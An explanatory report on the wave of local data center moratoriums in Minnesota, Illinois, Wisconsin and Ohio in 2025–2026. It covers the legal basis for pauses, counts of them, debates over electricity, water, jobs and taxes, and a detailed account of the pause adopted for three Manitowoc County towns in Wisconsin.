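# Data center pauses in Minnesota, Illinois, Wisconsin and Ohio in early 2026

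## What a data center pause is and where four states stood in February 2026

A data center pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications to build data centers. A growing number of U.S. cities, counties and rural townships adopted pauses from 2025 onward, as technology companies looked for sites for the computers that run artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them had no rules specific to data centers, and a pause gave them time to write some. By the end of February 2026, the movement had reached Eagan, a suburb in Minnesota; Aurora, a city in Illinois; three rural towns in Manitowoc County, Wisconsin; and dozens of council and trustee meetings in Ohio.

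### What a data center needs

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for others, together with the power and cooling equipment those computers need. The owner of a colocation data center rents space and power to many customers. A hyperscale data center is much larger, often drawing hundreds of megawatts, and usually serves one big technology company.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so the operator has to cool the building day and night. Many operators use chillers, machines that cool the water or air carrying heat away from the computers. Some cooling systems also use a lot of water. Diesel generators outside the building provide backup power if the grid fails. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of development pauses across the country, puts the continuous outdoor noise from cooling equipment and generators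 at 75 to 85 decibels.

According to Bommarito, a single hyperscale building may cover 250,000 square feet and draw 200 to 400 watts per square foot, up to 50 times as much as a typical commercial building. That comes to 50 to 100 megawatts for the building. A hyperscale campus may occupy several hundred acres.

Sites like that are more often for sale on farmland and in the outer suburbs than in built-up areas. The money to buy them arrived quickly. Bommarito puts the industry's announced spending for 2024 to 2029 at more than $1 trillion. Some states courted the industry. WYSU's *Ohio towns are pushing back against data centers* reports that Ohio exempted the companies from sales tax on construction materials and that the state's rural communities became a favored location for large AI facilities.

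The proposals came to places whose zoning codes were not written with data centers in mind. Zoning is the local law that sets how land may be used and on what conditions. A data center uses as much power as heavy industry, yet a hyperscale facility may employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers. It fits poorly under "warehouse", "office" or "light industrial", the categories a small community's code is likely to contain. Bommarito found that local governments cited this gap more often than any other reason for adopting a pause.

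### How big is a megawatt?

The industry measures data centers by how much electric power they can draw at once, in megawatts (MW). The Star Tribune reported in February 2026 that a 10 MW facility once counted as large, while newer ones reach hundreds of megawatts. Eagan used 20 MW as one of the thresholds for its pause.

A household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which is close to the American average, draws an average of about 1.2 kilowatts (10,500 ÷ 8,760 hours). Twenty megawatts, or 20,000 kilowatts, equals the average draw of roughly 16,700 such households (20,000 ÷ 1.2).

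This equivalence is rough because it compares a data center running at full capacity with homes at their average use, and few data centers draw their full capacity every hour of the year. On the same assumption, 10 MW matches about 8,300 households and 100 MW about 83,000. A campus of nearly 600 MW that a developer proposed in Troup County, Georgia, would match about half a million. In Saline Township, Michigan, a utility won approval for a contract to supply a single project with 1,383 MW, which matches more than 1.1 million households.

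### What counts as a pause

Bommarito legally defines a moratorium as a temporary halt that accompanies an active planning effort and responds to concerns the local government has identified. Without an end date, the measure becomes a ban, and without the planning it becomes an arbitrary freeze, which a court may strike down. In *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), Minnesota's Supreme Court required a community that pauses development to act in good faith, limit the pause's duration, and proceed promptly with its study. In Minnesota, a moratorium is called an interim ordinance, a temporary law that protects a planning study while it is under way. The most common lengths nationwide are 180 days and one year.

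A permanent ban prohibits a land use with no end date, and a government must follow the full procedure for changing its zoning to pass one. It is easy to confuse with a pause because a pause can lead to a ban. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the National League of Cities, an association of municipal governments, knew of three permanent local bans. They were in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri, and all three places had begun with a temporary pause. Others ended their pauses and allowed data centers. Mason, Michigan, lifted its 90-day pause after less than five weeks because it had already created a new zoning district for them.

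When a council denies an application, it judges one proposal for one site under its existing rules. A pause should instead cover a whole category of development, and it doesn't decide the merits of any proposal. Bommarito warns that a pause aimed at one developer is weaker in court, especially if the same government has just approved a similar project for someone else.

A zoning change alters the lasting rules for land use. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not legally impose a blanket pause. It instead changed its zoning to require special approval for data centers, which owners could previously build as of right. A rezoning changes the zoning of only a particular piece of land, and a developer usually needs one before building a data center on farmland. Local officials often hope to finish a pause with a change to the zoning code,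 but a pause that expires without one leaves the old rules in place.

### Local power comes from the state

Loudoun County's difficulty came from state law. In the United States, the states hold the general power to regulate land, and a city, county or township has only the land-use powers that its state's constitution or legislature gives it.

States grant power to local governments in two main ways. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government may do only what the state has allowed, expressly or by clear implication, and courts resolve doubts against the local government. Under home rule, it may act unless the state forbids it. Many states mix the two. Ohio's constitution grants home rule to cities and villages, while townships and counties get their authority from statutes. A village and a neighboring township may therefore have quite different powers over the same developer. Existing zoning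 also matters. A data center in Preble County, Ohio, needs several planning commission approvals, whereas Hamilton Township, in the south of the state, has almost no zoning rules that address data centers.

A pause can fail quickly if the local government lacks the authority to impose it. The board of Logan County, Illinois, approved a 12-month pause in May 2026. *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the county's state's attorney then declared it invalid. By July, county officials were preparing to consider a $5 billion project. Even under home rule, a state legislature can take away the power to pause data centers, as West Virginia's did in 2025 when it barred local governments from pausing or banning them.

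### From September 2025 to February 2026

The four efforts began within about six months of one another.

- September 2025, Aurora, Illinois: the city adopted a 180-day pause, which put its end at around March 2026.
- September 2025 onward, Ohio: Jerome Township adopted a nine-month pause on September 3. Six more communities followed in December, the village of Lordstown in January and at least seven others in February.
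- Early 2026, Manitowoc County, Wisconsin: the towns of Mishicot, Two Creeks and Two Rivers, where a developer had been approaching landowners, petitioned the county for a pause. At the end of February the county board had yet to vote.
- February 17, 2026, Eagan, Minnesota: the city council adopted a one-year interim ordinance covering data centers above a certain size or close to homes.

At the end of February, Aurora had weeks left to finish its permanent rules, while Eagan had almost all of its one-year pause left. The Wisconsin towns had no pause. Ohio was the most active of the four states. WYSU reported that around 18 municipalities there had adopted a pause or were considering one. *Ohio Moratoria* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 15 measures adopted by the end of February: seven in townships, five in cities and three in villages.

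Eagan acted before anyone had officially proposed a new large project, and nobody had filed an application in the three Wisconsin towns. This is common. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) matched local restrictions with an inventory of 2,191 projects and found no recorded project in 256 of the 445 counties where a government had adopted a restriction. Developers may well have been quietly seeking land in some of those counties, as one was in Manitowoc County, since early approaches to landowners can leave no public record. The figure is therefore better evidence that local governments act before an application arrives than that they act unprompted.

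### Counting the pauses

Bommarito's inventory is the most detailed public list of these measures. He built it by using AI research agents to search municipal websites, meeting records and news archives in all 50 states. The agents collected about 4,400 documents. Language models then sorted the documents and extracted the details, and a manual review followed. The April 2026 edition has 222 entries in 30 states. About 207 cover data centers, and the rest concern battery storage, solar and wind power or cryptocurrency mining.

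The table gives the figures for the four states from his *State-by-State Moratorium Index* (2026), with later evidence beside them.

| State | Entries, April 2026 | In force | Proposed only | Ended | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 35 | 31 | 2 | 2 | 125 in force (September) |
| Illinois | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | At least 10 proposed or adopted (August) |
| Minnesota | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | At least 3 adopted (June) |
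| Wisconsin | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | At least 7 adopted (August) |

In the April columns, *Minnesota Moratoria* (2026) lists Eagan's ordinance as "pending", although the council had adopted it in February and a second field describes it as active. The entries for Madison and Manitowoc County in *Wisconsin Moratoria* (2026) have the same problem. "Pending" in these cases seems to refer to the planning study, which was still unfinished. The index correctly counts all three as in force.

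Ohio's 35 entries also include two proposals that had not been adopted, one in Cleveland and one that Archbold's village council had tabled, so Ohio governments had adopted at most 33 pauses. Maumee's entry is labeled "rescinded" in one place and "reported active" in another. Bommarito advises anyone relying on a particular row to look up the ordinance itself.

The list's omissions are a more serious weakness. Small townships often put no minutes online, and *Known gaps and limitations* (2026), the inventory's own account of its defects, recommends treating the total as a lower bound. The town of Cassville, Wisconsin, adopted a two-year halt in April 2026, according to WisPolitics' *Data center moratoriums on the rise*, but it does not appear in that month's edition of the inventory. By early June, WisPolitics had named five Wisconsin governments with pauses, including Madison and Manitowoc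 County. Dane County followed on June 4 (WisBusiness, *Dane County Board*, 2026) and Oneida County in August (Thoresen, *Oneida County passes one-year data center moratorium*, 2026).

Minnesota's later figure adds Minneapolis to Eagan and Carver. The Minneapolis pause was still a proposal in April, and the city council approved it in June (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council*). Illinois's August figure comes from the National League of Cities and counts both proposed and adopted pauses. Champaign County had enacted a one-year pause by July, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *People vs Machines II* (2026). Lake County approved an eight-month pause in September (Talamonti, 2026, *Illinois Quick Hits*).

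Ohio's number grew the most, from 31 in April to 125 in September. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) takes the later figure from a count the Ohio Capital Journal published on September 18. Different people made the two counts, so a more thorough search may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

National totals vary even more with the method. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had attempted a pause or a ban by August 2026, fewer than Ohio alone had in force a month later. Route Fifty cautioned that the list was far from exhaustive. Miklian used a later version of Bommarito's inventory and counted 603 data center restrictions through October 2026, after removing those still awaiting a vote. Of these, 534 dated from 2026 and 58 from 2025. The inventory's April edition had 59 entries for 2025 across all types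 of development, so the later searches found few missed pauses from that year, and most of the growth since April probably came from new votes.

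## Deciding whether to pause

A council that is uneasy about data centers can adopt a pause, keep applying its current rules, change those rules at once, or require its own vote on every project. To help it choose, the council can ask what a developer who applied tomorrow could build, and whether it would learn anything in the next year that would change its decision.

### Codes that don't mention data centers

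The best reason for a pause is a gap in the zoning code. Madison's mayor, Satya Rhodes-Conway, proposed a one-year halt because the city's code didn't define data centers, as Isthmus' *Madison moves to enact one year moratorium on data center construction* reported. A developer who applies before a city adds a definition may have a right to a decision under old rules that don't fit data centers.

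Lake County, Illinois, had the same problem and also needed time to adopt a pause. According to the Daily Herald's *‘Taking this issue extremely seriously’: Lake County pursues data center moratorium*, the county board sent a proposed definition and an eight-month pause to the same hearing. It also deferred data center applications for up to 120 days so that nobody could file while the hearing was pending.

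Critics reply that a council can write a definition in a few weeks, which is true, but limits on noise, water and generators take longer. WILL, a conservative legal group in Milwaukee, objects more bluntly. Its *Data Centers Don’t Require a Moratorium. They Require Leadership* calls a pause "the deliberate avoidance" of a decision and gives Dane County as an example, wrongly describing the county's 18-month measure as a pause on all data center development. Dane County (2026) announced that the pause covers only hyperscale data centers on land outside cities and villages, after a committee had narrowed it.

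WILL's general point has more merit. Some campaigners for pauses do want to stop data centers, and an organizer in western Wisconsin told WisPolitics that the aim for the summer was "as many moratoriums as possible". Whether a pause is an evasion depends on what the government does with the time. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that pauses work only if officials spend them gathering data, making the process more open and working with residents and the industry. The Monroe Times' *County approves data center pause* reports that officials in Green County, Wisconsin, planned to use 12 months to find out, among other things, whether the county had any suitable land, which is at least a question they could answer.

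### Secret negotiations

Supporters also want time because residents often learn of a project late. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (2026) describes nondisclosure agreements, contracts in which local officials promise to keep a developer's plans confidential. Officials in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000, kept Meta's $1 billion, 520-acre project hidden for more than a year.

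Wisconsin Watch counted seven major projects pending in the state, together worth more than $57 billion. Officials had signed NDAs for four of them, and the reporters also found secrecy in the other three communities. Tom's Hardware's *Wisconsin towns reportedly signed secret NDAs for billion-dollar data center deals* names Menomonie, Kenosha and Janesville as the remaining signers. The agreements limited what elected officials could tell the public while those officials were deciding on land use and incentives.

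Developers have a reason to be discreet, since revealing their interest in a site may raise the price of the land and alert rivals. That reason weakens once a company controls the land and is negotiating public incentives. Secrecy also didn't prevent the project's defeat in Menomonie, where WisPolitics reported that activists blocked a $1.6 billion proposal and pushed the city council to adopt data center rules in January.

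A pause is a poor remedy for secrecy, though, because it stops approvals but not confidential talks, most of which take place before anyone applies. A council that objects to NDAs can refuse to sign them or require a developer to identify itself a fixed time before any vote. Wisconsin's legislature could have settled the matter statewide. It considered four major data center bills in one session, on subjects that included NDAs, and passed none of them, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *The Data Center Reckoning Is Coming to Your State*.

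### Electricity bills

Other arguments for a pause are based on what officials don't yet know. Butler County, Ohio, adopted a six-month pause in June 2026. WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Commissioner Don Dixon does not oppose data centers in general but wanted to know first how much water and sewer capacity the county was committing and who would pay for the electricity.

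The effect of data centers on electricity bills depends on how regulators divide the cost, so neither the industry's claim nor its opponents' can be true in general. Tricia Braun, who directs the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, told WTAQ, a Green Bay radio station, that data centers wouldn't affect utility rates. Many opponents are just as sure that everyone's bills will rise.

A utility that gains a very large customer may have to build power plants and lines, and it recovers the cost through rates that state regulators approve. If the data center pays the full cost of what the utility builds for it, other customers owe nothing extra. They may gain, since the utility can spread its existing fixed costs over more sales. If regulators let the utility divide the new costs among all its customers, households pay part of them. Households are also at risk if the data center closes early or uses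 much less power than its owner forecast, because the utility still has to pay for what it built.

In Wisconsin, it had "yet to be fully determined" who would bear the cost of new infrastructure, according to a January report by the Wisconsin Policy Forum, a research group, quoted in Isthmus. The cost will be large if the forecasts hold. Bloomberg projected that data centers would use 8.6% of U.S. electricity by 2035, up from 3.5%. The U.S. Department of Energy has announced a data center in southern Ohio that would need 10 gigawatts, about a third of what all the state's power plants can supply at the summer peak. The plan includes up to 10 gigawatts of new generation, which would take much of the load off the existing grid but wouldn't by itself determine who pays.

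A town board doesn't set electricity rates, so it can spend a year studying how data centers would affect bills and still not know. A pause can give the board time to wait for a ruling from the regulators who do set rates. Moore (2026), in *Oneida County advances moratorium on data centers*, reported in May that Wisconsin's regulators were moving to shield ratepayers. Concern about bills is therefore a reasonable ground for a pause if a ruling is due before the pause ends, but a weak one otherwise.

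### Water and the type of cooling

Claims about data centers' water use differ because they refer to different cooling systems. *SWANCREEK TOWNSHIP TRUSTEES* (Davis, 2026) cites the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, a research organization, for the claim that large data centers need up to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people. Braun said that data centers use closed-loop systems and that these don't affect the local water supply.

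A data center with a "closed loop" can still consume a lot of water. The term describes the water that circulates past the computers, which the operator reuses. The heat in that water still has to leave the building. The operator can remove it by evaporating other water in a cooling tower, or by blowing outside air over coils, with or without chillers. The second method consumes almost no water on site.

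Evaporating a kilogram of water in a cooling tower carries off about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a facility that shed all its heat this way would evaporate roughly 9,400 gallons a day for each megawatt it drew. At 100 MW that is about 940,000 gallons a day, and a facility would have to draw more than 500 MW to evaporate 5 million. Towers also discharge some water to keep minerals from building up, but in a Midwestern winter cold air can remove much of the heat without evaporation.

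Both sides may therefore be right, but about different buildings. Dry cooling usually takes more electricity and needs large banks of noisy fans, and people already complain about noise near the existing data centers in Aurora. A council can ask an applicant which system it will use and cap daily water use in the approval. It first needs rules that let it ask, and a few months may be enough to write them.

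### Permanent jobs and tax revenue

One argument against a pause is that the community may give up construction work, permanent jobs and property tax revenue. Construction employs many people for a few years. A pause delays that work, and the community loses it if the developer goes elsewhere instead of waiting.

Data centers create few permanent jobs for the money invested. If a $1 billion project like Beaver Dam's employs 50 to 150 workers, Bommarito's range, the company invests between about $7 million and $20 million per permanent job. Factories and warehouses on the same land could well employ more people, but a town has that choice only if there is another bidder for the land.

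Property tax is the more serious argument, because a data center can add a lot of taxable value while sending no children to the local schools. But it is hard to establish how much it adds. In Logan County, Illinois, the developer Hut 8 projected up to $65 million a year in additional property taxes. Illinois Times reported that this was about ten times the estimate for a rival project by CyrusOne, although the two data centers would be roughly the same size. The county's supervisor of assessments had not yet received all the information she needed. If a board relied on the higher estimate when it voted and the lower one proved correct, revenue would fall short by more than $58 million a year.

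Tax breaks reduce the gain further. Wisconsin included data center tax breaks in a recent state budget, and WPR, the state's public radio network, found officials and critics divided over whether the projects would enlarge the tax base or hand public money to technology companies. The Center Square's *Large Wisconsin data center tax breaks make benefits unclear* (2025) reported that the state had already given up many of the usual benefits of a new business, including property and sales taxes. A council can make good use of a pause by having its own assessor check how much revenue would remain after every exemption. That figure also shows what the pause costs in revenue.

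### Landowners, neighboring governments and investors

A farmer with an offer from a developer may see a pause as neighbors interfering with the farmer's retirement. The owner can still sell, but a developer will often pay the full price only if the land can hold a data center, and the offer may expire before the pause ends. This loss is real, but its weight depends on the existing zoning. If the farmland must be rezoned first, the owner is asking the community for a new right, and the pause delays the answer. If the code already allows data centers there, the pause takes away a right the owner had, so the council needs a better reason and a shorter term.

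Another objection is that local pauses create a patchwork, in which a project can be banned on one side of a road and allowed on the other. Wisconsin's rules already varied from place to place before the pauses. Isthmus cites a 2023 state survey that found no zoning at all in 253 towns, a fifth of the total, and in a quarter of villages. Six towns in Dane County have left the county's zoning and write their own. Pauses add to the confusion, but lifting them all would not make the rules uniform, which only the state could do.

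Business groups worry more about reputation. The Greater Madison Chamber of Commerce opposed Madison's pause, and Braun hoped that pauses would not deter future proposals. WYSU's *Urbana passes moratorium on new data centers, leaving $1B proposal in limbo* (2026) reports that the city council in Urbana, Ohio, voted 6–1 in March 2026 for a 12-month pause, which left a $1 billion project unresolved. Investors also have reason to suspect that a pause will end in a ban. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends pauses of at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. It cites as a strong example Groton, Connecticut, where a one-year pause led to a ban on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet.

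A community can deter investors even if it doesn't pause data center development. Microsoft gave up a project in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 because residents opposed it. A developer may prefer to wait a year for rules rather than apply quickly and face a hostile hearing, especially if the council publishes a timetable and keeps to it.

### What Wisconsin voters think

Opposition among Wisconsin residents grew quickly. Marquette Law School (2026) polled 850 registered voters in the state on March 11–18, 2026, and 69% said that the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, while 30% said the reverse. The margin of error was 4.4 percentage points. The law school's national poll in April also produced 69%, which The Center Square's *Poll* reported as the view of U.S. adults, so the two results are easy to confuse.

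The question began, "There are several large data centers being proposed or under construction in Wisconsin." Respondents then chose the statement closer to their opinion, "even if neither is exactly right". The choices were that the benefits outweigh the costs or that the costs outweigh the benefits.

| Poll dates | Costs greater, all voters | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
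| October 15–22, 2025 | 55% | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| February 11–19, 2026 | 70% | 55% | 76% | 85% |
| March 11–18, 2026 | 69% | 62% | 69% | 77% |
| July 8–16, 2026 | 76% | 67% | 71% | 88% |
| August 12–20, 2026 | 78% | 64% | 80% | 94% |

The October question also mentioned that Microsoft had dropped a project after local opposition, so the comparison with February isn't exact. That seems more likely to have raised opposition in October than lowered it, so the wording is a poor explanation for the jump. Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, called the jump one of the most sudden changes of opinion in the poll's 14 years, according to Marquette Law School's own account.

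Marquette Law School found that by August, 67% of registered voters favored "a ban on data center construction for at least a year". Among Republicans, the split was 53% to 46%. The question mentioned no study or new rules, so it measures support for something broader than the usual local pause.

WILL cites polling in which two-thirds of Wisconsinites were unsure whether a data center could bring value to a community. This can be consistent with the Marquette results, since voters given only two answers may pick one without much conviction. In August, only 5% of voters named data centers as the issue that mattered most to them. In October, Martinez (2026) concluded in *Wisconsin Voters Hate Data Centers, But May Not Affect Election* that voters' dislike of data centers may not affect the election.

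The reasons voters gave are more useful to a council than the totals. In February, Marquette Law School asked respondents to pick up to two costs from a list of five. Water use came first at 52%, followed by the statement that AI "is not something we should develop" at 45%, higher electricity costs at 35%, new power plants at 31% and the loss of farmland at 20%. On a similar list of benefits, new jobs for technical workers and others led with 44%, ahead of local tax revenue with 35%, although a data center has more to offer in tax revenue than in jobs. A zoning study can deal with water use but not with a resident's objection to AI itself, so even a good ordinance will probably not end the opposition.

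### Three places that chose something else

Calumet County, Wisconsin, decided that it did not need a pause. Charniak (2026) reported in September, in *Why Calumet County hasn’t passed a data center moratorium*, that the county's zoning ordinance did not list data centers as a permissible use. Rebecca Roeker, an attorney advising the county, concluded that a pause would therefore be redundant. The county planned only to close possible loopholes.

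Madison's mayor saw a danger in the zoning code's failure to mention data centers, while Calumet County's attorney treated the same omission as protection. The right view for a council depends on how its own code treats unlisted uses. If the code forbids them, a developer must first persuade the board to change the law, and the board can refuse. If staff may classify a data center under a broader category, the omission offers no real protection. Calumet County already has several small data centers, so it was sensible to look for loopholes. Its ordinance also covers only the towns, while cities and villages such as Chilton may have their own zoning.

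Liberty Township, in Butler County, Ohio, permanently changed how it approves data centers instead. Its three trustees voted unanimously to send every data center proposal through the township's planned unit development process, which requires a public hearing and a final vote by the trustees. The rule took effect on August 21, 2026. Before that, a developer could build with the approval of the board of zoning appeals, and in some cases with no approval, according to WOSU's *Liberty Township residents will get to weigh in on future data centers* (2026).

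Todd Minniear, who chairs the trustees, said that they disliked the expiration date on a pause because they doubted that 12 months would settle the questions about data centers. Their rule, which requires a hearing and a vote, doesn't expire, and a developer can apply at any time. But unless the township also sets performance standards, such as a maximum sound level at the property line, trustees must work out what to demand while an applicant waits, and developers can't tell in advance what would pass. Molly Bryden of Policy Matters Ohio, a progressive research group, suggested that governments could write such standards during a pause. A township with both a pause and a vote requirement would have time to do that, and trustees would still vote on each project if the pause ended before the standards were finished.

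Swancreek Township, in northwestern Ohio, decided against a pause in April 2026. Trustee Rick Kazmierczak argued that a pause wouldn't change anything, because the trustees would still have to research the subject and decide on any project that came. He also thought that data centers were unavoidable, that they could bring the township millions of dollars and that newer ones needed much less water. Fulton County's economic development board had told him that no company was looking for a site there.

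With no developer in sight, the township lost little by declining a pause. Kazmierczak was right that a pause doesn't replace research, but it does let trustees finish that research before an application arrives. Swancreek had work to do, because its comprehensive plan, which guides its land-use decisions, was about 30 years old. Davis reported that Kazmierczak and a fellow trustee had attended a meeting where speakers recommended updating such plans to include a position on data centers. A township can update its plan without a pause, but if it does neither, it is relying on developers to stay away.

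### The split in Winnebago County

Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had no data center proposal either, and its officials disagreed about whether to pause anyway. In June 2026, County Executive Gordon Hintz asked for a 12-month pause. He told NBC 26 that nobody had contacted the county but that "we don't have anything on the books", and pointed to communities where development had moved faster than regulation (*Winnebago County considers yearlong moratorium on data centers*). Supervisor Andy Buck opposed the pause, which he saw as a way "to stop this for a while", and believed that "everybody can win", according to WTAQ's *Winnebago County will pursue 12-month data center moratorium* (2026).

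The county board later approved the pause. WHBY, a local radio station, reported that Supervisor George Bureau expected it to lead to better data centers, while Buck feared that the county would fall behind in a growing industry. Both were predicting how developers would respond to a year's wait, without an applicant they could ask. The pause applies only in Algoma, Omro, Neenah and Nekimi, the four towns where the county controls zoning. Its legality was uncertain even there, because Wisconsin's Legislative Reference Bureau had advised in June that counties cannot impose what state law calls a "development moratorium".

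## Finding who has the power to pause: the Manitowoc County towns in Wisconsin

The state law that cast doubt on Winnebago County's pause had already been an obstacle for Manitowoc County, on Lake Michigan southeast of Green Bay. The county board adopted a pause in April 2026 at the request of three towns, Mishicot, Two Creeks and Two Rivers. The towns had to ask because the county, not the town boards, issues most of the approvals a data center would need.

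### Offers for farmland

Companies looking for a data center site contacted the town of Mishicot in fall 2025. Seehafer News, a local news service, reported that town board chair Dean Anhalt told residents the companies were Cloverleaf and NextEra Energy, and that they had also contacted the county and other communities. NextEra owns the Point Beach nuclear plant in Two Creeks. Cloverleaf Infrastructure, based in Houston, assembles land and power for data centers, then hands the sites on. Isthmus credits it with brokering the deals behind the state's largest projects, in Mount Pleasant and Port Washington. WTAQ (2026) named another land scout, NSI Land Services, among the companies asking farmers to sell.

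Cloverleaf told NBC 26 that it was looking in Manitowoc and Kewaunee counties because they were close to the electrical grid (*Wisconsin lakeshore towns resist data center development on farmland*). It wouldn't discuss particular sites.

A project that wanted up to 6,000 acres reportedly offered one Mishicot farmer $70 million to $80 million. The offer is very unlikely to have been for all 6,000 acres, since that would come to only $12,000 or $13,000 an acre, roughly the price of ordinary farmland. USDA's *Wisconsin Agricultural Land Sales* reports that farmland that stayed in farming sold for an average of $14,084 an acre in neighboring Brown County in 2024. Data center developers pay much more. Homeowners in the village of Greenleaf, also in Brown County, told WTAQ (2026) about offers of $50,000 to $120,000 an acre. At those prices, the Mishicot offer would have covered about 580 to 1,600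 acres.

Completed sales are better evidence than offers. Wisconsin Watch (2026) found that one family in Port Washington sold 173 acres for $10.2 million, or $59,000 an acre, which it described as 17 times the fair market value. That implies a fair market value of only $3,400 an acre, so the multiple probably exaggerates the premium. The family got about four times the average price of farmland in Brown County.

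Anhalt also told WFRV, a Green Bay television station, that the companies wanted to lease land. A farmer who leased land to them would keep the title and receive an income, but couldn't farm the part the data center occupied.

Most of the landowners who spoke publicly had refused to sell. Anthony Barta, whose family keeps close to 1,000 animals in Two Creeks, wondered whether the herd could stay if a data center were built next door. Adam Diehl, another farmer whom Cloverleaf approached, turned down a rough price per acre because selling was "not the legacy that we want", although he saw some benefit in the jobs. Owners who were tempted to sell had good reason to keep quiet in front of their neighbors, so the news coverage may make landowners look more united than they were. At a town meeting, one Mishicot resident argued that no data center could come if nobody sold. That is true, but a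 developer would need only a few owners of large farms to sell.

Cloverleaf had already withdrawn from other sites. The Greenleaf offers came from a Delaware company called Bear Creek DevCo, whose address WPR matched to Cloverleaf's. Cloverleaf dropped that project in January 2026 after residents objected, and it also gave up on a site near the line between Kewaunee and Manitowoc counties. David Hardtke, chairman of the town of Carlton in Kewaunee County, asked the company for a public information meeting and said it refused. *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped* (Kertscher, 2026) reports a similar case in Columbia County, where a company dropped its proposal after a town chair insisted on a public process. Officials who decline to negotiate in secret can sometimes turn a developer away without passing an ordinance.

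### What the three towns asked for

On January 26, dozens of people packed a Mishicot restaurant to oppose a data center. A week later, Anhalt told a town meeting that no board member had signed a secrecy agreement and that the subject had been on the board's agenda since December 1. He was already considering a one-year pause with a possible six-month extension. He warned that if it ran longer, "any lawyer will say that you're doing this just to stop a project".

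The three town boards met together on February 12, in front of more than 70 residents, and each voted separately for the same resolution. The Town of Mishicot (2026) recorded its version as a resolution to petition the county board for an "Interim Control Ordinance Placing a Moratorium on Data Centers Not Yet Approved". The phrase "not yet approved" would have exempted any project that already had its permits, but no project had them.

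WTAQ (2026) reported that the towns asked the county for the one-year pause with the optional extension, research into the environmental and economic effects of data centers, and consistent standards across the county. Their stated concerns included property values, health and safety. Seehafer News also quoted their concern about an "overburdening of public services and infrastructure", meaning power and water utilities and the fire service.

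Anhalt said the towns were "not out to stop" data centers and only wanted to get rules in place first, though many of the residents who supported him did want to stop them.

### Why they needed the county

Manitowoc County controls zoning in all three towns, so a developer would apply to the county for a rezoning and for zoning permits. The towns had not imposed a moratorium themselves, although some news reports said they had.

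Wisconsin lets towns pause some development, but a town's moratorium applies only to requests made to the town. A town under county zoning can pause the division of land into lots. West Point, in Columbia County, did so while it updated its plan, and the state's court of appeals upheld the measure in 2008, according to the Wisconsin Towns Association's *Exploring Local Moratoria in Wisconsin* (2020), a presentation by the land-use scholar Brian Ohm. A pause like West Point's would do little to stop a company that bought whole farms and did not need to divide them.

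The towns did have another defense. Anhalt said that a data center would probably need a rezoning, which a town could veto. The county also tends to defer to its towns. NBC 26's *Three Wisconsin lakeshore communities unite to pass data center moratorium* reported that Tyler Martell, who then chaired the county board, couldn't remember the board going against a town on a rezoning in his six years there. His account fits Manitowoc County's *Minutes of the Regular March 30, 2026 Meeting* (2026), which list six ordinary rezonings, each with a letter of support from the town concerned and all approved by the planning commission.

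A town that can already refuse a project still has reason to ask for a pause, because a veto doesn't set a noise limit or make a developer repair the roads. Anhalt wanted such safeguards, along with protection for water and emergency services, written down before anyone applied. A town also loses its veto over land that a city or village annexes, because the city or village takes over the zoning. Isthmus reported that Beaver Dam had annexed town land for Meta's data center. The county's pause wouldn't cover annexed land either, because it doesn't apply inside cities and villages.

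### Can the state overrule local zoning?

In NBC 26's *Lakeshore communities fight data center development with moratorium push*, Anhalt gave another reason for the pause. He said most farmland in the county isn't zoned for large data centers, but the state can overrule county zoning.

He was partly right. Ohm's presentation lists land uses that local governments have limited power to regulate under state or federal law. The list includes large livestock farms, telecommunications facilities, wind farms and large solar installations, but not data centers. It dates from 2020 and is not presented as complete, but the officials and state analysts who discussed Manitowoc County's pause in June 2026 cited no state override for data centers either.

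Anhalt had also worried that a data center wanting renewable energy would bring wind turbines and solar panels to the area. Both are on Ohm's list, so the towns could end up with more control over the data center than over the equipment built to power it.

The legislature could still take away local control of data centers, and a county pause would not protect against that. State Senator Jamie Wall, a Democrat from Green Bay, expected lawmakers to return to the subject early in the session that begins in January 2027. Wall wanted statewide "guardrails", which could help towns or override them, depending on what the legislature writes.

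### From the hearing to the vote

The county's planning commission held its hearing on March 30, after publishing notices in the local newspaper on March 16 and 23. About a dozen people spoke, all against data centers. When the commission asked whether anyone opposed the pause, nobody in a crowd of about 70 raised a hand, according to WTAQ (2026). All five commissioners present voted for the pause. One of them, Dave Korinek, said the county knew little because "we don't have the companies here telling us exactly what they're doing".

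The county board took up the ordinance on April 28. Manitowoc County's *Meeting of the County Board of Supervisors* (2026) records that fifteen residents spoke. Twelve opposed a data center in the county, two supported the pause, and one, Tom Sheley of Two Creeks, said he was not opposed to a data center. One speaker told the board that a 100 MW data center uses as much electricity as 8,000 homes, but the figure is closer to 83,000.

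Ohm advises that a pause needs a legitimate planning purpose, and in court a developer could use the speeches by so many outright opponents to argue that the county's real purpose was to keep data centers out. The supervisors' statements help the county. Kevin Behnke said the vote was neither for nor against data centers. He expected the ordinance changes to take "all of a year" and found the added property value attractive.

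The board amended the ordinance twice before the final vote. One amendment lengthened the pause from 12 months to 18 and passed 22–1, although local radio reported that vote as unanimous. The other, which passed 17–6, exempted small facilities. The board then adopted the amended ordinance unanimously, 75 days after the towns petitioned for it. Nobody applied to build a data center in those 75 days, though a developer could have.

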